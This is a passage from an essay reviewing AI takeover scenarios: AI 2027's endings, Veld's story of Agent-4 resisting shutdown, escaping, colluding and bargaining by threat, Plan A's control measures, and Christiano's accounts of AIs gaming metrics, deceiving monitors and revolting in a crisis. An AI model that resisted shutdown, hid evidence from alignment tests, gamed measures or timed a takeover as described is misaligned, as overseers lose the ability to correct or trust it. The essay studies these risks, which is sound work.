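AI Futures Project doesn't think this arrangement can last, because the public will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give way or use its AIs to end democracy, and the group finds both outcomes plausible. A superintelligent adviser would have seen the choice coming, so the real struggle probably took place inside the committee in 2028, out of public view. If its members chose to keep power, they could probably keep it indefinitely. That could be a point of no return for everyone outside the committee, even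 though the AI is aligned.

The group says the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. It wrote the ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control, and it does not recommend the choices the characters make.

### An AI that goes quietly

Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and in October 2027 the country's newspapers are discussing whether to switch it off. In the slowdown ending, it responds by sticking more closely to its assigned tasks. This is strange under the rule for acting or waiting, because Agent-4 is about to lose its position and its chance to design a successor.

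In comments that AI Futures Project published with the January 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo admitted that the slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and thought the AI would realistically find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping from the data center.

The original version can be defended. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and much worse at office politics, or the committee might lock its memory before it has time to react. But it would be hard to surprise the system in charge of the company's security. If Agent-4 did resist, the vote to slow down would no longer be safe, because it could set off an attempt months before one could feasibly succeed. The attempt would probably fail, but it might still leave copies of Agent-4 beyond anyone's reach.

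### When the shutdown leads to a bargain

Steven Veld explores that possibility in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Its two main changes to *AI 2027* are that Agent-4 fights back and that OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. It also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

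The first public warning comes in May or June 2027, when a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely used safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the model's records that it knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers. Neuro-2 had learned in training that speed earned rewards. It wasn't trying to gain power, so this was not defection. But the deaths lead to protests, federal oversight and a $1.5 billion spending package for research on understanding and controlling AI, which leave the government better prepared for what comes next.

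In September, OpenBrain's researchers write their memo about Agent-4, as in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 expects that they may shut it down, and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft. In China the copy meets Deep-1, DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. The two agree to cooperate, and Deep-1 improves so much with Agent-4's help that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

The memo reaches the press on 10 October. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other's alignment under government supervision. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. After a week and hundreds of tests, the human scientists still find the results ambiguous. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is more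 likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but by then Agent-4 has hidden others around the world.

In November Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers the others 15% of its AI computing power if they accept inspections. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Some put it in charge of weapons, and it gains access to the others' weapons by hacking, though neither it nor Deep-2 gets into any country's nuclear command systems.

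### What a 10% chance can buy

By late November the two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against one another. Waiting would lower their chance, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them. They first try to provoke a wider war. On 4 December, Iran attacks an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues its AI research. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. With a world war unlikely, the two AIs contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement.

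Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 would look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 would get more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts.

The side with a 10% chance of winning gets 75% of space, and both sides can gain from this deal if they value different things. To illustrate with figures that are not Veld's, suppose the two AIs care only about space. Fighting gives them a 10% chance of getting all of it, so any deal that gives them more than 10% is better. Now suppose the Americans place 80% of the total value on Earth and 20% on everything beyond it. The deal gives them all of Earth and a quarter of the rest, worth 0.8 + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.85. A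 war with a 90% chance of victory would be worth at most 0.9 to them, and if it destroyed just 6% of what they won, its value would fall to about 0.846, making the deal the better choice.

In these figures, the AIs gain a great deal because the two sides want different things and because war would hurt people much more than it would hurt the AIs. But the threat works only if Elara-3 and the White House believe it. Veld argues that it is credible because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have little to lose. They expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they think the prize is large enough to justify risking destruction. Human leaders and Elara-3 are more cautious, and Elara-3 itself tells Washington that the two AIs don't fear retaliation as human leaders would.

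The rule for acting or waiting leaves out a third option, which is to bargain. An AI that would probably lose a fight can still use the damage it could do to get something in return for not fighting. But it has to bargain while its threat is credible, which for Agent-4 and Deep-2 means within a few months. Kokotajlo wondered whether the United States might have kept racing and won everything. If Elara-3 had become superintelligent first, it could easily have defeated Agent-4 and Deep-2.

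### From interdependence to an enforcer

Agent-4 and Deep-2 are allied out of self-interest, not trust. Each would do best to cooperate until it could take power alone, then turn on the other. They keep cooperating because neither ever becomes strong enough to do so. Deep-2 has influence over China's government and armed forces, Agent-4 has its host countries and its skill at AI research, and neither could resist the United States without the other. If one had pulled far enough ahead to win alone, the other would have had a strong reason to expose it.

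Their deal with Elara-3 can't rest on the same balance, which is about to change. Elara-3 might become superintelligent or, less probably, the other two might develop decisive weapons. So the three AIs design Consensus-1, an enforcer that will be more powerful than any of them. Officially, it enforces an arms control treaty that limits AI development. Only the highest levels of the American government know that it will also enforce the division of space.

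Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until the new chips are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the high-speed connections between many of the remaining chips, so nobody can train a new model. The economy suffers badly, and the treaty could collapse at any time, which would send Agent-4 and Deep-2 back to planning a takeover. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and the immediate danger to the AIs is over, although they aren't entirely certain they built it correctly.

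The decisive moment comes at a different point here than in the race ending. Agent-4 openly resists human control in November 2027, when it would probably lose. Resistance first becomes likely to succeed about a year later, in late 2028, when Consensus-1 has enough chips to enforce the terms whatever people want. In the race ending, resistance becomes likely to succeed before an AI attempts it.

Late 2028 is also the point of no return. Before then, a government could leave the treaty, at the risk of war. Most governments pass this point without knowing it, because they think the treaty covers much less than it does. The White House knows and accepts it. In the decades that follow, people spread across their quarter of space while authoritarian governments, including China's, fall to an American-led world government. The authoritarian leaders learn only then that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed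 them.

Veld was surprised that the story ended so much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Earlier drafts ran into problems when they left out Consensus-1 or had it serve many countries' interests. But Veld took Consensus-1, which enforces the deal, from *AI 2027*, so the resemblance is weak evidence that such deals are a natural outcome. Veld acknowledges that the resemblance might reflect a lack of imagination. Veld also chose a future in which the deal holds, partly because a world war is harder to model.

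Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. One reader doubted the beginning, arguing that four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day and that it might take ten thousand to change policy. This objection matters because without the early outcry, the government might have treated the ambiguous tests as a reason to carry on.

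### Plan A: agreeing before the threat

The two governments in Veld's story reach an agreement only after a drone strike and a nuclear threat, whereas in *AI 2040: Plan A* they reach one before any AI is strong enough to threaten them. The AI Futures Project has superintelligence arrive in 2040 with the deal and in 2030 without it. Thomas Larsen, one of the group's researchers, told Axios that the changes should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

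According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control if the present race continues. But he told Lawfare that Plan A is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices made in it. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the plan, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it has reason to. His post is a personal account that the group hasn't officially endorsed.

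According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the deal begins when each country declares its computing power and the world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal at its most basic level, with the advantage that researchers could find out what is dangerous and stop doing it.

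The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace existing chips through sales records. Each country puts its chips in data centers that the other can inspect, so neither has to trust the other. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. From the early 2030s, the countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant people.

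### When the AIs could first win under Plan A

Millions or even billions of these AIs then work on alignment and most of the world's other problems. The plan depends on control, meaning measures that should keep people safe even if the AIs are misaligned. Connections to the data centers are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people. The models' reasoning stays readable because the companies no longer have to sacrifice safety for speed. If an AI makes progress towards escaping, people are prepared to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

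Alexander accepts that none of this would hold a true superintelligence, so the plan delays building one. If the controls work, the AIs can't win during the pause. First feasible success and the point of no return come on the same day, around 2040, when people deliberately hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. The AIs then have the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and can refuse a groundless order to launch them. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership still make day-to-day policy. After the handover, the AIs could probably resist successfully if they wanted to, and people couldn't force them to give the power back.

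The AIs might also become able to win earlier by giving advice, which is how Agent-5 gained control of the government in the race ending. Under Plan A, AIs do most white-collar work, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, and voters and politicians rely on AI forecasters to judge policies. An AI can give bad advice without leaving its data center. If the advisers were misaligned and worked together, first feasible success could arrive years before 2040 without anyone noticing.

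Plan A guards against this by having AIs from competing companies and countries check one another. In both *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario, the misaligned AIs join forces instead. Plan A has many more AIs, and people can read their reasoning, which should make a conspiracy harder to arrange and easier to find. The plan's safety in the 2030s depends a good deal on whether that is enough to prevent one.

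### What has to be shown before the handover

In Alexander's version, people must be very certain that the AIs are fully aligned before handing over authority. But most of the alignment research comes from AIs that might not be aligned, so people must first make them trustworthy enough to do honest research. The AIs then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. In the best case, they produce a new, more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment people can prove.

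Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets two conditions for deferring to AIs. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must be good at aligning the next generation of AIs, buying more time, and making sound strategic decisions. An honest AI with poor judgement could still build a successor that takes over.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a supplement to Plan A that requires the first AIs in charge to be aligned, wise and competent enough, though not perfect, that each generation they build will be better than the last in all three respects. The roadmap calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference".

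The roadmap, which describes itself as a very rough draft, addresses Plan C, a less fortunate situation in which one responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and no treaty protects it. People then have only months to do work that they would have years for under Plan A. The roadmap considers a misaligned takeover arguably the most likely outcome under Plan C. It also expects real companies to do worse, by increasing capabilities too fast and letting AIs take charge without ever deciding to.

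More time might not fix everything. A reader pointed out that the plan relies on AIs to settle hard philosophical questions, such as what counts as torture in a rule against it. In a discussion of the plan by AI Futures Project, one of the authors replied that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and "is indeed a big concern", and that they wished they had thought and written about it more carefully. The author hopes that many people will make progress on it during the years they have with roughly human-level AIs. Philosophical competence may be the hardest part of the standard to verify, because people can't easily check an answer to a question they don't know how to answer.

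In the story, the handover leads straight to superintelligence, but Alexander says this is only to keep the narrative moving. If the AIs in charge said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

### If the deal breaks down

The group does not expect the agreement to last forever. Alexander compares it with New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and with the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Even while a deal holds, a secret project could use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, though the group calculates that it would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Training also gets cheaper every year, and once a university-sized computer is enough to build a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find them all. Because of these risks, the plan sets a date instead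 of pausing for fifty years.

hardlyworking1 describes how the plan tries to keep AI progress reversible through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The idea is to prevent either side from breaking the deal and then using the computing power built up under it to win the race.

The effects of the deal collapsing would depend greatly on when it happened. If it collapsed in 2031, the world would return to something like the race it had just left. In 2037, both countries would have AIs as capable as the best human researchers, and the algorithms would be public. With all the chips still running, superintelligence might be only months away, leaving the governments little time to respond to any warning. Destroying the chips would delay superintelligence, but the algorithms would still be known.

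A reader raised a related problem with Plan S, a stricter alternative that freezes AI capabilities for longer but lets chip factories keep growing slowly. In AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, the reader argued that decades of better and cheaper chips could make the eventual race much faster, and that the freeze might then do more harm than good. A delay in capabilities can therefore shorten the time between the agreement's failure and the decisive moment. The reader would cut chip production and ban research into more efficient chips.

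### Objections to Plan A

The most common worry is that China would cheat. A reader of AI Futures Project argued that signing the deal while running a secret project would benefit China whatever happened, because the deal would slow America down. According to the plan, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would fall far behind the public project and need over a decade to become dangerous. This depends on the 1.5% estimate being accurate and on the secret project making no great breakthrough. China also has a reason to sign honestly, because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

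Some people who otherwise support the plan have criticized Total Research Transparency because published techniques might make existing open models, which anyone can download and modify, much more dangerous. Publishing discoveries also can't be undone if it proves to be a mistake, which conflicts with the plan's aim of keeping progress reversible. Some critics want governments to restrict the spread of research instead. One author has replied that this would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the evidence for its safety. The author was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them and the drawbacks could be reduced.

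Another reader of the AI Futures Project's work objected to how much power the deal would give governments, since it requires the United States and China to monitor the world's AI computing in real time. In the slowdown ending, a committee of at most twenty people gains decisive power because it controls the strongest AIs. Plan A is meant to avoid this by dividing control between rival countries and opening the research to everyone, but the inspectors' power would be hard to limit.

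Plan A keeps the AI companies private throughout. In a comment under AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, a reader who admired its detail questioned whether politicians would ever see AI the way its authors do. The reader argued that a president might regard China and AI as separate problems, and that if voters became frightened enough, a candidate's simplest promise would be to take over the AI companies, which existing US laws might allow. The reader also doubted that a government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed in it, or bother making a deal with China if it didn't.

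## "What failure looks like": slow loss of control and sudden collapse

In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), nobody chooses the year in which AI systems become able to win, as governments do in Plan A, and people may never find out when it was. Christiano, who has led OpenAI's team for aligning language models, thought AI catastrophe probably wouldn't match the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. In Part I of his alternative, society gets better and better at improving whatever it can measure, and human judgment gradually stops mattering. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence behave well until society depends on them too heavily to recover from their failure. Then many of them stop behaving well at about the same time.

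Both parts assume that developers have not solved alignment and that AI improves slowly enough for companies and governments to use it throughout the economy before the disaster. If progress were much faster, Christiano would expect something closer to the usual picture, with the same problems arising inside a single laboratory.

### From counting crimes to hiding them

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was any good. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to do more for persuasion than for understanding. Similarly, reported crime is easier to reduce by trial and error than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to increase than control over resources.

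Reported crime usually falls when crime falls, so it is a sensible measure for police to use, but it can become misleading when it affects officers' careers. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' promotion and pay. At first it made cities much safer. Then officers began to misreport crimes or leave them out, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders to raise their activity figures. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough, but the measure had clearly become misleading, and no AI was involved.

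An automated police system could test far more ways of lowering the count of reported crimes than any officer could. As crime falls, each further honest reduction gets harder, but discouraging a victim from filing a report does not. Christiano expects such a system to hide its failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens, while people report feeling safer. In Clarke's example, even a system that aimed only to reduce today's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't file any.

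People eventually caught the officers who were gaming CompStat. Clarke thought they might have more trouble catching an AI, because machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that humans are even harder to interpret, so replacing officers with AI systems one at a time shouldn't make tampering much harder to find, though replacing a whole department with a single system might. Clarke mostly agreed, but pointed out that an organisation made of AIs need not resemble a human one. A new AI could start as a copy of the chief, for instance, instead of working its way up, so people might understand each AI fairly well and still not understand the department.

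For a while, people in Christiano's story notice when a measure goes wrong, improve it, and ban the worst abuses. But as society gets more complicated, choosing better measures becomes too hard for people, so they hand that job to AI systems that also learn by trial and error. Those systems need a score of their own, which has the same problem.

Investors who are wealthy on paper lose control in the same way. They own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Christiano gave a fuller version in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. He described a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but somehow nothing happens, and the person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. He called this his default picture of how people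 lose control.

### Which dates survive the slow decline

Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Many ordinary people have a vague sense that something is wrong, but their campaigns for reform are badly aimed. Experts disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer and the AI systems' behaviour looks much like corporate lobbying. Some people therefore recognise the loss of control early, others never do, and the disagreement is never settled.

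Part I has no clear attempt date either, because the AI systems could defect thousands of times without any one act looking like a rebellion. Christiano expects large reform efforts to meet opposition from millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal. For example, a police system might undermine a new method of counting crimes because the count would go up. Whether that is defection depends on why the system does it. Manipulating the figures to get a good score is closer to cheating than to seeking power, but working to stop its operators from replacing it is defection in the full sense.

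The scenario still has a first feasible success and a point of no return, although nothing visible marks either. Christiano's remark about consensus is about what people recognise, and the balance of power can shift even if they don't notice. At some stage, a determined government could still have replaced the police system and rebuilt honest crime figures. Later it would probably have failed, and later still it would have had no chance. The systems resist only when somebody tries to change them, so a society that never tries will not learn which stage it has reached.

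Christiano told Filan that he expected people to make little effort to keep the future on track, so he pictured a gradual drift. If people were unhappy and pushed back hard, he thought the result could be violent conflict, with AI systems by default running most of the militaries that mattered. Part I therefore gives no date for a takeover attempt partly because he predicted that people would do little to prevent the drift. If the public were more determined, the same AI systems might have to resist openly.

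### Why people might not turn back

The scenario in Part I requires that people keep using systems that are harming them, and Clarke offers five reasons why they would. Companies and governments that give up AI fall behind those that keep it. The people who profit from it lobby against regulation. It is hard to tell whether the arrangement is bad, especially when every available statistic is improving. Clarke thinks these three reasons explain why people would be slow to stop, and that the loss of control could become permanent because people come to depend on the AI systems and the systems oppose attempts to take influence back.

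To show how strong dependence can be, Clarke imagines research finding that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity. With AI, people might also lose the skills they would need to manage without it. If most doctors and lawyers were AIs, society would have little reason to keep paying for medical and law schools that train humans.

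Clarke's closest historical parallel is the British colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them richer at first, and each tribe had a strong reason to buy guns, because tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. To pay for guns and tools they sold land, which brought more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once well established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future. No single land sale was the point after which the Māori could not have reversed this.

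Shah thought the parallel was surprisingly good, and considered dependence and opposition the main reasons to expect people to get stuck. Clarke was more cautious and called such historical examples far from decisive. Clarke had picked cases where people did get stuck, and suggested that later work look for cases where people recovered despite the same pressures. The British also had their own aims and an army, so New Zealand is a better guide to AI systems that actively resist than to systems that merely chase bad statistics.

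If the AI systems offered no resistance, people could in principle rebuild what they had lost, however difficult that was. Training new doctors, for example, would take decades but would still be possible. Part I becomes irreversible much more easily if its systems protect themselves, which brings it closer to Part II than its quiet tone suggests.

### Systems that want influence

Training repeatedly adjusts an AI model, keeping the changes that improve its score. A model that seeks influence for its own purposes will tend to score well, because developers give more work and trust to models that perform well. Training may therefore favour influence-seeking models without anyone intending it. "Influence" in *What failure looks like* includes controlling the military as well as persuading people, and Christiano later explained in a comment that military control was a central example.

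Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They might be common, because many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid them.

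Influence-seeking AI systems could be extremely difficult to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, influence-seekers can gain it by seeming nice. People can catch an influence-seeker only while they understand something it doesn't. Once AI systems can outthink people, people have to rely on other AI systems to catch influence-seekers, and training could make those systems seek influence too.

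### A failure that people can't repair

At first, influence-seeking systems cooperate, like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They earn money for their owners and give sensible advice so that more people consult them. Christiano fears a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time.

The systems' incentives change once society could no longer recover from such a failure. Until then, they do best by cooperating with existing institutions, but afterwards they can gain more by securing influence over whatever comes next. This change can happen without any system becoming more capable, if society comes to depend more on the machines or people become less able to cope without them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the change comes mainly from Agent-5's growing abilities.

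As an invented example, suppose people could restore 30% of a country's critical services by hand in ordinary times, but only 15% during a war, when engineers are at the front and spare parts are scarce. If the systems behind 20% of those services fail together, people can recover in peacetime but not in wartime. So a revolt that would have failed the day before the war succeeds on its first day, even though the AI systems are no more capable. And if bombing has already knocked out 10% of services, the AI systems need to take down only a little over 5% more, compared with over 30% in peacetime.

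The same figures show why the break would probably come in a crisis. Suppose people could restore 40% of services in 2035, and this share falls by two percentage points a year as experienced staff retire, reaching 30% in 2040. Suppose also that a war always halves the share. A 20% failure then becomes unrecoverable in wartime just after 2035, and in peacetime just after 2045. In the decade between, the country can recover from such a failure only if it doesn't coincide with a war or similar emergency. If the chance of such an emergency is 10% a year, there is about a 65% chance of at least one in that decade.

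Christiano gives two reasons for expecting the catastrophe during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Recovery would first become impossible during such a crisis, and the shock would also set off the first failures. A few automated systems go wrong, which makes conditions stranger, and others start failing because they face situations unlike anything in their training. Frightened people make mistakes too. Some of the systems may be exploiting the crisis while others are simply broken, and from outside this might be hard to tell from the collapse of any other complicated system. But afterwards people share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems they probably can't remove.

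A crisis can also end before any system acts. If peace returned in 2041 in the invented case, people could again restore 28% of services and so recover from a 20% failure. Success would have first become feasible when the war began, then stopped being feasible for several years. A system that expected peace would therefore have a strong reason to act quickly, unlike Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, whose chances of success kept improving.

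### Would the systems act together?

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether influence-seeking systems would want a catastrophe. The most influential ones would have the most to lose, so they might police one another and make society more robust. Ngo compared the danger to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might not recover from that even now, but this doesn't make it likely. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each AI system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that many Chinese commanders had become warlords at about the same time without especially strong coordination.

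Christiano answered the question more fully in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk from February 2023. Once the AIs can win by acting together, it makes sense for each to join only if the others will. Two situations are stable. In one, every AI expects the others to side with people, so none revolts. In the other, each expects the rest to revolt, so joining in is safe.

A war can trigger a revolt by previously obedient AI systems by making it harder for people to notice trouble and respond. The first few systems to misbehave can also trigger one, since the others see that people are losing control and decide to join. The more easily the AIs could win together, the fewer it takes to start the revolt. Christiano compared this to a human uprising or coup, and it doesn't require a secret plan. By this stage AI systems would also do most of the monitoring and law enforcement, so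 many of the systems meant to stop a revolt would be deciding whether to join it.

This largely answers Ngo, but it depends on the AIs judging the moment correctly. If a few moved too soon, the rest would stay loyal and people would get a very clear warning. It also depends on many AI systems having the same flaw. Christiano called outcomes like this fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, but did not think them very likely.

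Christiano also said that AI systems acting together would become able to take over even in his optimistic futures, but that people in those futures wait until they have good reason to believe the systems wouldn't try. First feasible success therefore occurs in his good futures as well as his bad ones, much as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and in Plan A.

### Orders that nobody carries out

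Part II can also end without visible destruction. As governments automate their police, bureaucracies and armed forces, leaders come to depend on a complicated chain of machines to carry out their decisions. One day a general gives an order and the machines ignore it. The government panics, but it has to respond through the same machines, and Christiano thinks "the game may be up" then.

Here the attempt date and the recognition date both fall on the day the order is ignored. First feasible success came earlier, perhaps by years, and the point of no return may have too. If a general had tested the system with an unwelcome order a year before, he might have discovered the problem, or the system might have obeyed perfectly because it was waiting for something more important. Christiano adds that a bloodless takeover could also happen through legal means or deception, in which case there might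 be no order for the machines to refuse.

### Small failures and good repairs

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects AI systems to fail badly from time to time. An automated company might run off with its investors' money. A law enforcement system might start seizing resources, then try to defend itself when people move to shut it down. He expects people to understand in general terms what is going on, but not how serious the danger is. Reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive, so they might not act without a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

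Christiano explained to Filan why good repairs could have this effect. An employee who cares only about the next performance review might fake the week's figures. The manager can respond by judging the work over a month, which teaches the employee that short-lived frauds get caught. Each repair of this kind works and makes the employee more useful, but the only frauds left are ones that would take longer to discover than any the manager has seen. With AI, the last of these is a fraud that people never discover, or discover only when they no longer control the reviews.

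The repair might also have made the AI honest. In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a system that misbehaves, gets a low score and learns from it. It might learn not to misbehave, or only not to misbehave in ways that people will notice and punish. Either result would remove the behaviour that people had seen, and he did not know which one training would produce. Even if an AI took over a whole country and developers used that as an example of what not to do, other systems might learn that only a bigger attempt would work.

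He did expect evidence before that stage. He thought that if the problem is real, researchers would probably be able to demonstrate it clearly in a laboratory, and AI systems in ordinary use would do some crazy things, such as disabling the server they were running on. People would need some imagination to connect a disabled server with a takeover. He would have been surprised to see a warning as plain as an AI seizing a country. He also doubted that weaker evidence would make people stop developing AI. He expected companies to carry on building language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

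More recently, researchers at Redwood Research made a similar prediction in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* about AIs that mainly want to score well on the task in front of them. They expect people to notice misbehaviour from such systems at first, but think it might never be incriminating enough to make anyone much more careful. They also give reasons to think these AIs are safer than others. People could often give them what they want using few resources, and an AI that cares only about its current task has less reason to conspire with copies working on other tasks.

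A long quiet period after a series of repairs would be as hard to interpret as the decline in Agent-3's lies in *AI 2027*. It would help to know what the repairs changed. A system that behaves well only where its operators can check has probably learned what they check, and tests it can't anticipate might reveal this. But a sufficiently capable system would be better at anticipating tests than people are at inventing them.

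Clarke added that the speed of AI progress affects whether warnings help. If AI improves very quickly, the first serious warning might also be the last, but if it improves slowly, people might get used to the problems, as they did with climate change. Clarke was very unsure which is worse but leaned towards faster progress, because institutions respond slowly even after a scare.

### A world full of cameras

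Christiano wrote another story in 2021, which follows the incidents and repairs in much more detail. It describes an outer alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue the goal their training rewarded, but that goal was the wrong one. Their goal is for everything to look good to people, including people who check carefully later. Christiano made alignment somewhat harder in the story, and society more competent, than he expected in reality.

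The story begins with a boom. AI systems run factories, design robots and decide where to invest, and soon people can judge them only by results. Some of the results turn out to be false:

- A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which regulators eventually shut down.
- A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it.
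- In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything there seems fine.

People fix all of this. They penalise the AIs for any fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and check the city by satellite. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can see it. When it becomes possible for criminals to steal and kidnap with untraceable drones, cities build automated defences and governments write new rules that make attacks traceable. Nobody really understands how the rules work, but people can see that they are safe.

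For some time, people can still shut the whole thing down, but no country can do it alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and life is getting better in every way they can measure. Meanwhile, AI systems take over building sensors and investigating complaints. Eventually people can find out whether a factory is making household goods or weapons only by asking another AI. They train some AIs to look for danger, but these always find something frightening, and people can no longer separate real warnings from false ones.

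The end comes suddenly, when machines break into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centers, and permanently change the records used in training to show perfect results. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts are not especially surprised, because they had seen no way to build better checks in time.

This story has a moment when resistance first succeeds, and it comes late. An AI with secret goals of its own would only have to stop people from taking back what it had seized. The AIs in this story must also keep all bad news out of the records, so they would count a successful takeover as a failure if it showed up on camera. Christiano therefore thought that AIs with hidden goals would usually strike somewhat earlier. The AIs in this story probably make their attempt soon after it could succeed, since they gain nothing by waiting once they can control every record.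 The point of no return comes before the attempt, at some unmarked date after people stopped being able to check the machines for themselves.

One reader asked why no inspector AI earned a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that people must be unable to recognise the plan as bad even when another AI points out the problem. He agreed that this was among the story's most pessimistic assumptions. If people could understand such warnings, they would train AI systems to give them. He thought the AIs would compete constantly, as the marketing systems of rival burger chains would, but many of them would get what they want if people were permanently deceived, so they might not need an explicit agreement.

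### How far apart the two parts are

Christiano's readers have disagreed about how peaceful Part I is meant to be. An article in Vox presented it as a story about people becoming irrelevant, and Carl Shulman objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the original wording hid the fact that AI systems eventually seize power by force. Christiano partly agreed. He still thought developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people for some time and that these would look fine on video even after things had gone wrong, but he expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps about a year later.

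He also conceded that Part I was misleading about time. He had focused on the slow decline because it contained the last chances to prevent disaster, but it might seem very short to an observer. He wrote that if AI had transformed the solar system by 2050, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened between 2048 and 2049. In 2021 he told Filan that one to five years would probably pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making human work obsolete.

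The two parts can also happen together. In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke considers a combination more likely than either part alone. Part II begins in the world of Part I, with its false statistics and growing dependence. The sudden collapse is one way for that world to end. A society that can't trust its own figures would find it harder to notice influence-seeking systems and to know how much it could still do without automation.

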